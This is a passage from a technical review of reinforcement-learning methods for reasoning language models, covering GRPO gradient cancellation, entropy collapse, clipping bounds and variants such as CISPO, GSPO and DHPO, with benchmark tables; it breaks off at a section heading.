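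The factor for two different tokens is usually near zero, but not when they are likely alternatives to each other. Suppose the model gives "so" and "thus" a probability of 0.5 each at two positions, and samples "so" at one and "thus" at the other. The factor is then −0.5, so lowering the probability of "thus" in a wrong response raises the probability of "so" in a correct one.

### How cancellation works as a filter

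The cancellation hypothesis follows from adding these influences over a group. Pick any direction in parameter space, for example the one that makes a certain phrase more likely in a certain kind of context, and let $m_i$ be how strongly response $i$ pushes along it before its advantage applies. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, so the total push is

$$\sum_i \hat{A}_i\, m_i = \sum_i \hat{A}_i\, (m_i - \bar m),$$

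where $\bar m$ is the average of the $m_i$. The update responds only to differences between responses. In the group with one correct response out of four, a stock phrase that all four use equally gets 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. A step found only in the correct response gets +1.73, and a mistake that two of the wrong ones share gets −1.15.

Cancellation also makes the update smaller. If the four responses have gradients of length 1 with an inner product of 0.6 between any two, the squared length of their weighted sum is 1.6, compared with 4 if the gradients were perpendicular. Measurements by Mishra and colleagues suggest that the contributions from responses to the same prompt overlap heavily. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the contributions of up to eight responses lay mostly along about two directions. Cancellation requires this kind of overlap, although Mishra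 and colleagues read it as a weakness of GRPO.

Training only on correct responses with a fixed positive advantage still gives a correct gradient on average, because the baseline can be any constant. But within one batch, it reinforces everything in those responses, including stock phrases, and this noise averages out only over many more samples. Training on wrong responses as well removes much of the noise within the same batch.

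### Tests of the mechanism

Cheng and colleagues tested the coupling by removing selected tokens from the loss and comparing the result with the normal update. For each candidate token, they checked whether including the removed tokens raised its probability. Random tokens raised it about 50% of the time. Tokens that were copies of the candidate and that the model had drawn with low confidence raised it 75% of the time. The rates for tokens that met only one of these two conditions were 66% and 43%.

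This is good evidence that the coupling exists in the full network, but it doesn't show how strong the coupling is in ordinary training. The test used plain gradient descent, because the first step of Adam keeps little more than the sign of each parameter's gradient. The last layer is also only a rough guide to the whole model, since updating it alone moved about 70% of tokens in the same direction as a full update.

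A second test compared the joint update with an update on correct responses only, starting both from the same model and batch. The correct-only update mostly boosted symbols, determiners and other template tokens, while the joint update shifted the boost towards nouns, verbs and conjunctions. This fits the hypothesis, but part of speech is a crude measure of whether a token contributes to the reasoning.

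The third test is more direct. Cheng and colleagues sampled tokens that the update had boosted or suppressed and estimated how much each one helped. They generated 256 continuations from just after the token and 256 from just before it, then computed

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{\text{success rate after the token} - \text{success rate before it}}{1 - p}.$$

Dividing by $1-p$ corrects for continuations that start before the token and then produce the same token, so the result compares the token with its alternatives. Boosted tokens had higher values than suppressed ones in both correct and wrong responses. Even in wrong responses, where every token had a negative advantage, the update tended to raise the probability of the better ones. Repeating the update on the same batch widened the gap.

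The gap was largest among roughly the 40% of tokens with the highest entropy. It was smaller when the sample was limited to the most uncertain tokens or widened to include more confident ones. This lends some support to selecting tokens by entropy, but suggests that a cut at 20% may leave out useful tokens. The smaller gap at the most uncertain tokens is compatible with the high forking values that Zhao and colleagues found there, because those values measure how much a choice matters, not whether an update favours the better option. Estimates for confident tokens are also very noisy, because at a probability of 0.99 the division multiplies the sampling error by 100.

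These values don't prove that cancellation is responsible, because any reasonably accurate policy gradient should raise better tokens more often than worse ones. The gap grew when Cheng and colleagues raised the batch size from 16 to 96 or used more responses per prompt, as the hypothesis predicts, but more samples would make any gradient estimate more accurate. The stronger evidence for cancellation comes from the comparison with correct-only training and from what happens when correct and incorrect responses no longer share an update.

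### Batches that keep the two sides together

Training code often breaks this balance by accident. In these experiments, each round produced eight responses to each of 128 prompts, and the optimiser made four updates with 256 responses each. The standard code split the responses by token count, so responses to the same prompt could end up in different updates. If the correct response with an advantage of +1.73 comes first and the three wrong ones come later, the first update reinforces the phrases they share at full strength. Later updates can't exactly reverse this because the model has changed by then.

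The first remedy, query-preserved mini-batching, keeps all the responses to a prompt in the same update. The second, reward-balanced batching, collects responses until correct and wrong ones each make up a minimum share of the update. That share was a quarter for the smallest model and half, meaning equal numbers, for the other two. Neither remedy changes the weight of any token within a response. The table shows average accuracy in percent over six maths benchmarks.

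| Model | GRPO | Prompts kept together | Rewards balanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The 7.2-point gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is partly due to the GRPO baseline collapsing during training. The 1.7-point gain on Qwen3-4B is probably a better estimate of what the changes add to a run that doesn't collapse, but Cheng and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so it's unclear how much of that gain could be chance. Qwen3-4B's score on the 2025 AIME fell from 24.2% to 23.0%.

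The theory supports the first change better than the second, balancing rewards. A complete group's advantages add up to zero whether one response is correct or half are, so shared directions can cancel without equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses. Balancing also discards some responses and changes how much each prompt counts, and either effect could explain part of the gain. The runs didn't use DAPO's rule of discarding prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong, and a comparison with that rule would show whether balancing adds anything to it.

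In another run, Cheng and colleagues put correct and wrong responses into separate updates. Performance dropped substantially, as the hypothesis predicts. But alternating between updates that only reinforce and updates that only suppress could also destabilise training for other reasons.

### Where cancellation fails

The filter needs enough correct and enough wrong responses. When nearly all the responses were correct or nearly all were wrong, the gap in value between boosted and suppressed tokens shrank and sometimes became negative, meaning the update boosted worse tokens than it suppressed. With few responses per prompt, a harmless phrase may appear only in the correct ones by luck, so no wrong response cancels its reinforcement. This can happen on a hard problem with one correct response in sixteen, where that response's advantage of +3.87 makes the accidental reinforcement strong.

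Coupling can also damage correct responses. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds that pushes from wrong responses can leave the probability of correct ones almost unchanged or even lower it. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools. It finds that the effect is worse when the model considers the wrong responses unlikely, and when their internal representations resemble those of correct responses. The same similarity lets the pushes on stock phrases cancel. In the last-layer formula, only the mix of correct and wrong responses in the group distinguishes a phrase that doesn't matter from a sound step in a solution that later goes wrong.

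Even where cancellation works, it leaves noise, and a good estimate of how each token changes the chance of success could remove it. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) estimates this change by comparing each token's probability with and without the correct answer in the prompt, then adding up the evidence along the response. It reports gains of up to 6.0 points on AMC 2023 and 5.2 on AIME 2024 over methods that include GRPO and DAPO. *GRPO-$\lambda$* (2025), a different method from λ-GRPO, also reports significant gains over GRPO from weighting tokens by their position.

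Explicit weights may also help by compensating for poor batching. If the training code splits a prompt's responses across updates, a mask on near-certain tokens could remove some of the reinforcement that wrong responses would have cancelled in the same update. The mask's advantage over uniform weighting might then shrink once batches keep those responses together. Cheng and colleagues didn't combine their batching changes with an entropy mask or any other token weight, so nobody knows how much the gains from batching and weighting overlap.

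## Confident tokens and the loss of exploration

Even when uniform weighting credits the right tokens, it usually lowers the model's average entropy, often to near zero, a fall researchers call entropy collapse. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models from four families on maths and code, and entropy collapsed in all of them. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates.

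The loss of exploration can limit later learning because GRPO only reinforces what the model samples. If the model tries a correct approach in 1% of its responses, about 15% of groups of sixteen responses contain it. If that share drops to 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups do.

### How one token moves the entropy

If the model gives one token a probability of 0.90 and another 0.10, the entropy is 0.325 nats. Reinforcing the likely token until it reaches 0.95 lowers the entropy to 0.199. Reinforcing the unlikely one until it reaches 0.15 raises the entropy to 0.423. A negative advantage reverses both effects, so penalizing the likely token raises entropy and penalizing the unlikely one lowers it.

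Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, derive the size of each effect. For a small step $\eta$ along the logit gradient of a token sampled at probability $p$, the entropy at that position changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{d\eta} = -A\,\Phi(p), \qquad \Phi(p) = p\,(\ln p + H) - \sum_j p_j^2\,(\ln p_j + H).$$

They call $\Phi$ the entropy sensitivity function. It is positive for tokens above a threshold probability and negative for tokens below it. The threshold varies by position but is always above $e^{-H}$. In the 90/10 example, the rates are as follows.

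| Token sampled | How often | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (0.90) | 90% | −0.040 | +0.040 |
| Unlikely (0.10) | 10% | +0.356 | −0.356 |

The unlikely token changes the entropy nine times as much, but the model samples it a ninth as often. If both tokens have the same advantage on average, the effects cancel exactly, and Luo and colleagues prove that this holds for any distribution. For small steps, then, entropy falls only if likely tokens also tend to have higher advantages. Luo and colleagues also give a common explanation of entropy collapse, that likely tokens outnumber unlikely ones among the tokens that training reinforces, but their result shows that this isn't enough by itself.

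### Entropy falls when the model's preferences are right

Cui and colleagues express this as a covariance. Under the plain policy gradient, one step changes the entropy at a position by about

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{k \sim p}\big(\ln p_k,\; p_k A_k\big),$$

where $A_k$ is the average advantage of responses that continue with token $k$. If the 90% token leads to success more often than its rival by a margin $\delta$, entropy falls at a rate of $0.036\,\delta$. If it leads to success less often by the same margin, entropy rises at that rate. Falling entropy is therefore partly a sign that the model's preferences were right and that training strengthened them.

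To check the theory, Cui and colleagues treated each whole response as a single choice and measured the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The covariance stayed positive throughout and closely followed the fall in entropy. It was also larger on easy prompts, where the model's most probable answers are more often correct.

They also fitted a curve linking validation accuracy $R$ to average entropy $H$:

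$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data, but hardly on the algorithm. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling of $b - a$. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, for example, accuracy is 34% at an entropy of 0.6 nats and can never pass 50%. Curves fitted to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

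Cui and colleagues conclude that the model trades entropy for accuracy and stops improving when the entropy runs out. A curve that fits the data well can't establish this, because accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first and then level off, so a simple curve could link them even if neither caused the other. Their attempts to keep entropy up are also evidence against a simple trade. When they added an entropy bonus to the objective, small bonuses had little effect and a large one made entropy explode. An intermediate bonus held entropy steady but didn't improve accuracy. A penalty for moving away from the original model also steadied entropy but lowered accuracy. They acknowledge that the curve may not be universal, since other models and training data have shown different patterns.

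### Restraining a few extreme tokens

Their two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, act on very few tokens. Both give each token the score

$$c_i = \big(\ln p_i - \overline{\ln p}\big)\big(A_i - \bar A\big),$$

where the bars are averages over the batch. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the score averaged 0.003 over all tokens and 5.65 over the top 0.02%. Clip-Cov takes the tokens that score between 1 and 5, picks some of them at random, equal to 0.02% of the batch, and removes their gradients. KL-Cov keeps every gradient but penalises the model for changing its predictions at the highest-scoring tokens, which make up 0.2% of the batch for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for the 32-billion one.

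Clip-Cov's formula mostly selects tokens other than the ones Verma describes as its targets, which are confident choices that training reinforces too aggressively. With eight responses per prompt, no advantage exceeds about 2.65. A near-certain token has $\ln p$ close to zero, so its score can't be much more than 2.65 times the average entropy. If the average entropy is 0.3 nats, that limit is about 0.8, which is below Clip-Cov's lower bound. A score of 5.65 would require an average entropy above 2 nats.

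Very high scores instead come from unlikely tokens in wrong responses, where both factors are negative. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, also found that extreme positive scores were more concentrated in failed responses. In the 90/10 example, punishing the unlikely token lowers entropy and is one of the two combinations with a large effect. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov therefore mainly soften the punishment of unlikely tokens, much like Lp-Reg.

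On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy over seven maths benchmarks averaged 38.6% with GRPO, 38.8% with the raised upper clipping bound used in DAPO, 40.4% with Clip-Cov and 40.6% with KL-Cov. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the averages were 45.8%, 47.2%, 50.3% and 52.2%, in the same order. After entropy levelled off under GRPO, it was more than ten times higher under KL-Cov. However, Cui and colleagues saw no relationship between the entropy level they maintained and the model's accuracy, so the gains may depend more on which tokens the methods protect than on how much entropy they preserve.

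### Masking what the model has mastered

*UloRL* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) masks tokens in correct responses if the model sampled them with a probability of at least 0.99. In Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, entropy fell during ordinary training but rose with the mask.

The size of this effect is surprising because each of these tokens barely changes the entropy. Reinforcing the likely token in a 99/1 choice lowers entropy at a rate of 0.0009, about a fortieth of the rate for the likely token in the 90/10 example. Without the mask, the rare draws of the 1% token raise entropy enough to offset these small decreases exactly. The mask removes the likely draws and keeps the unlikely ones, so the remaining updates in correct responses raise entropy.

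The mask also doesn't apply to wrong responses. A stock phrase that appears in both correct and wrong responses normally gets positive and negative updates that roughly cancel, but with the mask it gets only the negative ones. This too makes the model less sure of tokens it had mastered. The experiment is good evidence that such a mask raises entropy, but weaker evidence for Du and colleagues' explanation that overtraining on mastered tokens causes the collapse, because removing the positive updates raises entropy whatever caused it to fall.

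Because entropy that keeps rising also destabilises training, the full method applies the mask only to correct responses whose average entropy is below 0.2 nats. Entropy then stayed near that target on all three models. Du and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter model with responses of up to 128,000 tokens. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 70.9% to 78.6% without the mask and to 82.8% with it. On BeyondAIME, another set of maths problems, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 57.1% without the mask and to 60.2% with it. The mask accounts for about a third of the improvement on each test. Du and colleagues did not include a control that masked random tokens at the same rate.

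### Raising the weight of unlikely tokens

STARE, which Zhao and colleagues used as a baseline for CreditFilter, gives more weight to unlikely tokens in correct responses. It takes the 10% of tokens with the highest surprisal across the batch's correct responses and multiplies their advantage by 1.1, but only while the batch's average entropy is below a target of 0.3 nats. Otherwise every weight is one. A second version also multiplies the advantage of the most surprising 10% of tokens in wrong responses by 0.9.

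Such a small weight can be enough because the change in entropy is a small difference between large opposing effects. Suppose that in one batch the effects that lower entropy add up to 1,000 and those that raise it add up to 980, including 490 from unlikely tokens in correct responses. Entropy then falls by 20. Multiplying the 490 by 1.1 adds 49, so entropy rises by 29 instead, and any weight above about 1.04 would be enough to make it rise. The experiments fit this explanation. With the target switched off, a weight of 1.01 slowed the fall in entropy, 1.05 made entropy rise steadily, and 2 made it diverge. With the target on, weights from 1.05 to 1.5 all kept entropy near 0.3.

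Luo and colleagues compared STARE with a baseline that combined GRPO with DAPO's token pooling and prompt filtering. STARE's average accuracy over six maths benchmarks was 3.4 to 5.9 points higher than the baseline's in each of six set-ups. The set-ups covered models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and one of them used tools.

The timing of the gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the best evidence that lost entropy limits learning. After 1,000 steps, STARE scored 38.0% on AIME 2024 and the baseline scored 35.2%. By then the baseline's entropy was close to zero and its accuracy had nearly stopped improving. After 4,000 steps, STARE had reached 44.2% and the baseline 37.1%.

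The choice of tokens seems to matter less than the effect on entropy. Luo and colleagues tried eight rules that raise entropy by giving tokens more or less weight, depending on whether they are likely or unlikely and whether their advantage is positive or negative. All eight beat the baseline on AIME 2024, scoring 39.6% to 44.2%. Target entropies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 nats gave 40.4%, 43.2% and 42.8%. Cui and colleagues also held entropy steady, using an entropy bonus, but saw no gain, which is hard to reconcile with these results. One possible reason is that a bonus rewards uncertainty directly, even where certainty is justified, whereas STARE only changes how strongly the model learns from its rewards.

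### When training neglects confident tokens

Confident tokens include the steps of calculations, closing brackets, recalled facts and the token that ends the answer. A correct response needs nearly all of them to be right, so small losses of confidence add up. If a calculation takes 50 tokens and the model gets each right with probability 0.999, the whole calculation is right 95% of the time. At 0.99 per token, that falls to 61%, and at 0.95 to 8%.

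A mask based on entropy could miss this entire decline. In a choice between two tokens, a probability of 0.95 means an entropy of 0.199 nats, far below 0.672, the threshold for the most uncertain fifth of tokens in Wang and colleagues' sample. Uniform weighting would correct the decline, but the mask would leave the token out of the update until the probabilities were close to 60/40. The decline isn't inevitable under a mask, since updates at uncertain positions also affect confident ones, and Wang and colleagues' masked models scored well on long problems. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes masking all low-entropy tokens as potentially unstable. Its method keeps those tokens in the update and penalises large changes to them.

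Entropy masks also make confident mistakes harder to correct. If the model misremembers a formula with 99% confidence, the wrong responses contain the signal that could correct it, but an entropy mask discards that signal at the position of the mistake. UloRL keeps the signal because it masks tokens only in correct responses. This may be one reason UloRL avoided the damage that Yang and colleagues saw when they masked high-probability tokens on logic puzzles, although UloRL's threshold is also stricter and the tasks differ.

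Training less on confident tokens may also leave answers unfinished. Models trained with the plain top-20% window produced more responses without a final answer than those trained with CreditFilter, which keeps some weight on every token of a correct response. Weaker training on the tokens that end an answer is one possible cause, but the masked models also reason for longer, which could have the same effect.

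Once a model stops finishing its answers, it may not recover. Yu and colleagues describe a Clip-Cov run on Qwen2.5-7B whose accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Neglect of tokens in training is not an obvious cause, because Clip-Cov affects so few of them. But when every response to a prompt fails, every advantage is zero, so the model gets almost no signal for learning to finish again.

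### When low entropy is harmless

Average entropy can fall without any loss of useful variety. Suppose the average is 0.2 nats in successful responses and 0.4 in failed ones. If the success rate rises from 30% to 70%, the overall average falls from 0.34 to 0.26, even though neither kind of response has become less varied. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six methods and found higher entropy in failed responses than in successful ones in all twelve final models.

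Accuracy didn't rise and fall with entropy in those runs. GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, but its models still solved 61.0% of MATH500 at 3 billion parameters and 71.0% at 7 billion. At 3 billion, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and the highest average accuracy over five benchmarks. Near-zero entropy may still limit accuracy, since DAPO reached 77.2% on MATH500 at 7 billion. Each method was run only once, so these rankings are uncertain.

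Yu and colleagues argue that the harm comes from losing distinct correct strategies. To measure this, they group correct, validly reasoned responses by method of solution and take the exponential of the entropy over the groups, which gives an effective count of methods. A model that uses two methods equally often has a count of 2, and one that uses them 90% and 10% of the time has a count of 1.38. If a model only stops varying its wording within each method, its token entropy falls but the count doesn't change. Every trained model they could assess had lost some strategies. Models that kept more tended to solve more problems when given many attempts, though Yu and colleagues treat that link as exploratory.

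Verma's search agents illustrate both kinds of low entropy. In the first version, average entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps, the responses to each prompt became similar, and learning stalled. A later version used Clip-Cov, and its entropy drifted from about 0.73 to 0.64. Between steps 500 and 750, its accuracy rose by 8.4 points on one question-answering test and 5.6 on another. Verma takes this as a sign that the gradual fall in entropy was helping, but each test had only about 36 questions and a margin of error of around 16 points, so the gains could be chance. In a separate group of runs, Verma calls low entropy "productive sharpening" and advises interpreting it alongside validation results.

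No single level of entropy marks a failure. Verma's first agent started below the targets that UloRL and STARE use, and the later one stayed at more than twice STARE's target. Reward differences within a group disappear even when every response is correct, although Verma treats their disappearance as the same failure as collapsing entropy. The success rate distinguishes the two cases when the responses to a prompt are nearly identical. If they are all correct, the model may have little left to learn from that prompt, but if they are all wrong, it has stopped sampling the alternatives it needs.

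## Clipping and penalties that differ from token to token

Clipping in GRPO and DAPO causes some of the fall in entropy. It applies the same bounds to every token's importance ratio, but the ratio measures relative change, so a likely token's probability can change much more in absolute terms than an unlikely token's.

### Equal bounds, unequal room

When the upper bound on the probability ratio is 1.2, the common default before *DAPO*, a token sampled at a probability of 0.01 in a correct response loses its gradient once its probability passes 0.012. The bound never affects a token sampled above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, because its probability would have to exceed 1. For a token sampled at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08.

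The table gives the probability at which each bound takes effect and how far the token's logit must move to reach that probability if the other logits stay fixed.

| Probability when sampled | Upper bound (1.2) | Logit rise needed | Lower bound (0.8) | Logit fall needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.18 | 0.008 | 0.23 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | never | – | 0.72 | 1.25 |
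| 0.99 | never | – | 0.792 | 3.26 |

Clipping allows unlikely tokens a smaller absolute change in probability, up or down, and their larger gradients make them reach the limits sooner. It has no effect on the first update on a batch, so it matters more when training makes many updates per batch. Clipping limits how fast a token's probability changes, but not its final value. A token whose probability rose to the upper bound in every batch would go from 0.01 to 0.5 in 22 batches with a bound of 1.2, and in 16 with DAPO's bound of 1.28.

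In the *DAPO* runs, the tokens that hit the upper bound had an average probability below 0.2. Raising the bound to 1.28 increased entropy and improved the AIME 2024 score from 36 to 38. The lower bound stayed at 0.8, because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), a comparison of training techniques, also found that a higher upper bound slows the fall in entropy in models that had already had alignment training.

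The importance ratio weights tokens unequally even inside the clipping bounds, because it multiplies their gradients. In a correct response, a token whose ratio has risen to 1.2 gets 1.5 times the weight of one whose ratio has fallen to 0.8. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) argues that this weighting is backwards, because the token that has become less likely needs the larger update, and that the effect reinforces itself. In wrong responses, the ratio gives more weight to tokens that have become more likely, which are the ones the update should correct.

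In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to reason more briefly by giving zero reward to any response over a length limit, and looked at which tokens clipping removed. Clipping affected about 1% of tokens, but these included many words such as "Wait", "Hmm", "Alternatively" and "thus". Clipped tokens had much lower probabilities than the rest, and those that hit the upper bound also had higher entropy. With a higher upper bound, entropy dropped at first and then rose. The full recipe cut response length by more than 70% without losing accuracy, though it also changed how the advantages were normalised and which prompts were used.

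Liu and colleagues, in their work on heterogeneous tokens, found that high-entropy tokens often hit the upper clipping bound and that low-entropy ones, mostly formatting and useless code, often hit the lower bound. Based on the arithmetic in the table, these low-entropy tokens were probably unlikely choices at positions where the model was confident, because a token sampled at a probability of 0.99 would reach the lower bound only if its logit fell by more than 3 within one batch.

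### The two bounds push entropy in opposite directions

The upper clipping bound lowers entropy because it cancels some of the reinforcement of unlikely tokens, which would have raised entropy. The lower bound raises entropy because it cancels some of the punishment of those tokens.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise. To isolate the effect of clipping, they consider random rewards, which on average leave entropy unchanged when there is no clipping. Their result can be written with the entropy sensitivity function $\Phi$ from *STARE*, which is negative for unlikely tokens:

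$$\Delta H \;\propto\; P_{\text{low}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\Phi \,\big|\, r < 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}\big] \;-\; P_{\text{high}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\Phi \,\big|\, r > 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\big].$$

$P_{\text{low}}$ and $P_{\text{high}}$ are the probabilities that the current model draws a token that has moved past the lower or the upper bound. If those tokens are unlikely, both expectations are positive, and the two bounds have opposite effects. Park and colleagues prove that this holds with high probability when a single token dominates the position. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, one token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. When they trained a model with random initial weights, whose predictions were nearly uniform, clipping neither raised nor lowered entropy.

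The proof assumes separate parameters for every context, so Park and colleagues also tested the effect directly on a real network. They made one ordinary update, copied the model and the optimiser's state, and varied only the clipping in the next update. Switching on the lower bound raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats, and switching on the upper bound lowered it by 0.0015 to 0.0016. With both on, entropy was about 0.0009 nats lower than with neither. If every update had that effect, a hundred of them would lower entropy by 0.09 nats, a large drop for a model whose average entropy is around 0.3. With random rewards and clipping bounds of 0.2 on each side, entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, even though the rewards carried no information to learn from.

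With real rewards, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times in each setting and tested it on four maths benchmarks. Removing the upper bound raised the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5%, but average accuracy hardly changed, going from 38.0% to 38.2%. Removing the lower bound instead reduced the share solved to 50.2% and average accuracy to 35.6%. Looser upper clipping therefore seems to widen the range of problems a model can solve without making a typical attempt more accurate.

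Removing either bound also made the results less reliable. The standard deviation of average accuracy on MATH500 rose from 2.0 points with both bounds to 11.0 without the upper bound and 12.5 without the lower.

### Keeping the gradient of clipped tokens

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a more severe version of the problem. Training made 16 updates from each batch. Words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha" were rare in the base model, and their ratios jumped after the first update, so clipping excluded them from the remaining updates. DAPO's higher bound helped less in this set-up.

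MiniMax's remedy, clipped importance-sampling-weight policy optimisation (CISPO), clips the ratio but keeps the gradient:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(\hat r_{i,t})\,\hat A_i \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})\Big].$$

Here $\hat r_{i,t}$ is the clipped ratio, and $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) means the optimiser treats that ratio as a constant. MiniMax tuned only the upper bound and effectively used no lower bound. The table compares the factor that multiplies each token's advantage under DAPO and CISPO, with a cap of 1.28 for both.

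| Sign of advantage | Ratio | DAPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.5 | 0 | 1.28 |
| Positive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Negative | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Negative | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.28 |

Under CISPO, clipping never stops a token from being updated. A "Wait" in a correct response is reinforced through all 16 updates, but an unlikely token in a wrong response is also penalized through all 16, with a weight that shrinks as its probability falls. According to Park and colleagues' analysis, the reinforcement should raise entropy and the penalty should lower it.

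When used to train Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO's maths problems, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 accuracy in half as many steps. MiniMax kept the method for its later models, described in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues found that, of the preceding year's algorithms, CISPO had the best asymptotic performance, the level at which results finally settle.

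### One ratio for the whole response

In July 2025 the Qwen team took a different approach in group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), which gives every token in a response the same ratio. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \ln r_{i,t}\Big).$$

GSPO's clipping keeps or drops a response as a whole. Within each response, GSPO weights tokens more uniformly than GRPO does, because every token's gradient has the same coefficient, $s_i \hat A_i / T_i$.

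The argument against token ratios is that the reward belongs to the whole response, so the weight should too. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) restates this argument using the probability of the full response under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. This ratio measures how far the sample is from what the model would write now, and weighting by it gives the correct expected reward for the current model. A single token's ratio corrects for the change at only one position, and the Qwen team regards the resulting updates as noisy.

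GSPO also departs from the exact correction, using the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the product is 2.72, while the geometric mean is 1.001. The geometric mean keeps the numbers stable but gives up most of the correction. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested whether the remaining weight matters by training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with and without it. The learning curves mostly overlapped, so GSPO's benefit probably comes from dropping whole responses that have drifted too far.

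The practical case for GSPO is strongest for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. After an update, the same token may go through different experts, and its probability can change sharply. The Qwen team found that GRPO could not train these models properly unless the software recorded and replayed the original choice of experts, which took extra memory and communication. GSPO needed no replay because sharp changes at individual tokens have little effect on the average over a response. If one token in a thousand has a ratio of 3 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the geometric mean is about 1.001.

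Numerical error also causes jumps. *MiniMax-M1* reports that the generation and training software gave noticeably different probabilities for the same tokens, which kept rewards from growing until MiniMax raised the precision of the output layer. An average over the response is again less sensitive to these errors.

On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, GSPO beat GRPO with replay using the same training compute, even though GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. The Qwen team concludes that token-level updates are inefficient. But the random-mask experiments showed that some models lose little when training discards most of the tokens, so redundancy among tokens may also help explain the result.

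The cost of a shared ratio is that it can't tell one part of a response from another, an objection that *HISPO* (2026) and others raise. Min, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences*, therefore mix the two ratios in dynamic hybrid policy optimisation (DHPO):

$$m_{i,t} = w_{i,t}\, r_{i,t} + (1-w_{i,t})\, s_i.$$

The mixing weight $w_{i,t}$ is either 0.5 for every token or increases with token entropy, so that uncertain tokens rely more on their own ratio $r_{i,t}$. DHPO clips each ratio separately before mixing, so a token whose own ratio is clipped loses only the part of its gradient that comes from $r_{i,t}$. With equal mixing and $s_i$ near 1, the token keeps a coefficient of about 0.5, whereas under GRPO the coefficient would be zero.

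Min and colleagues use bounds of 0.8 and 1.28 for both ratios. The bounds on $s_i$ should almost never apply, because $s_i$ reaches 1.28 only if the log-ratio averages 0.25 over the entire response. Equal mixing therefore mostly moves each token's ratio halfway towards 1 and preserves part of the gradient of clipped tokens.

The table gives average accuracy in percent over seven maths benchmarks. GMPO is another method that limits outlying token ratios by taking a geometric mean.

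| Model | GRPO | GSPO | GMPO | CISPO | DHPO, equal mixing | DHPO, by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 39.7 | 39.3 | 42.3 | 43.8 | 42.6 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 53.1 | 53.6 | 53.7 | 54.7 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 54.8 | 55.4 | 58.7 | 52.4 | 59.2 | 59.7 |

DHPO's better variant beats GRPO by 2.3 to 4.9 points, but it beats the best other method by only 0.5 to 1.0. Mixing by entropy does better than equal mixing on two models and worse on the third, so there is little evidence that entropy is the right basis for setting the mix. Among the older methods, CISPO ranks first on the two smaller models and last on the largest, which is the only mixture-of-experts model. This is consistent with the Qwen team's warning about token ratios in such models, though GMPO also starts from token ratios and did well on that model. GSPO gained at most 0.6 points over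 GRPO.

### Looser limits for uncertain tokens

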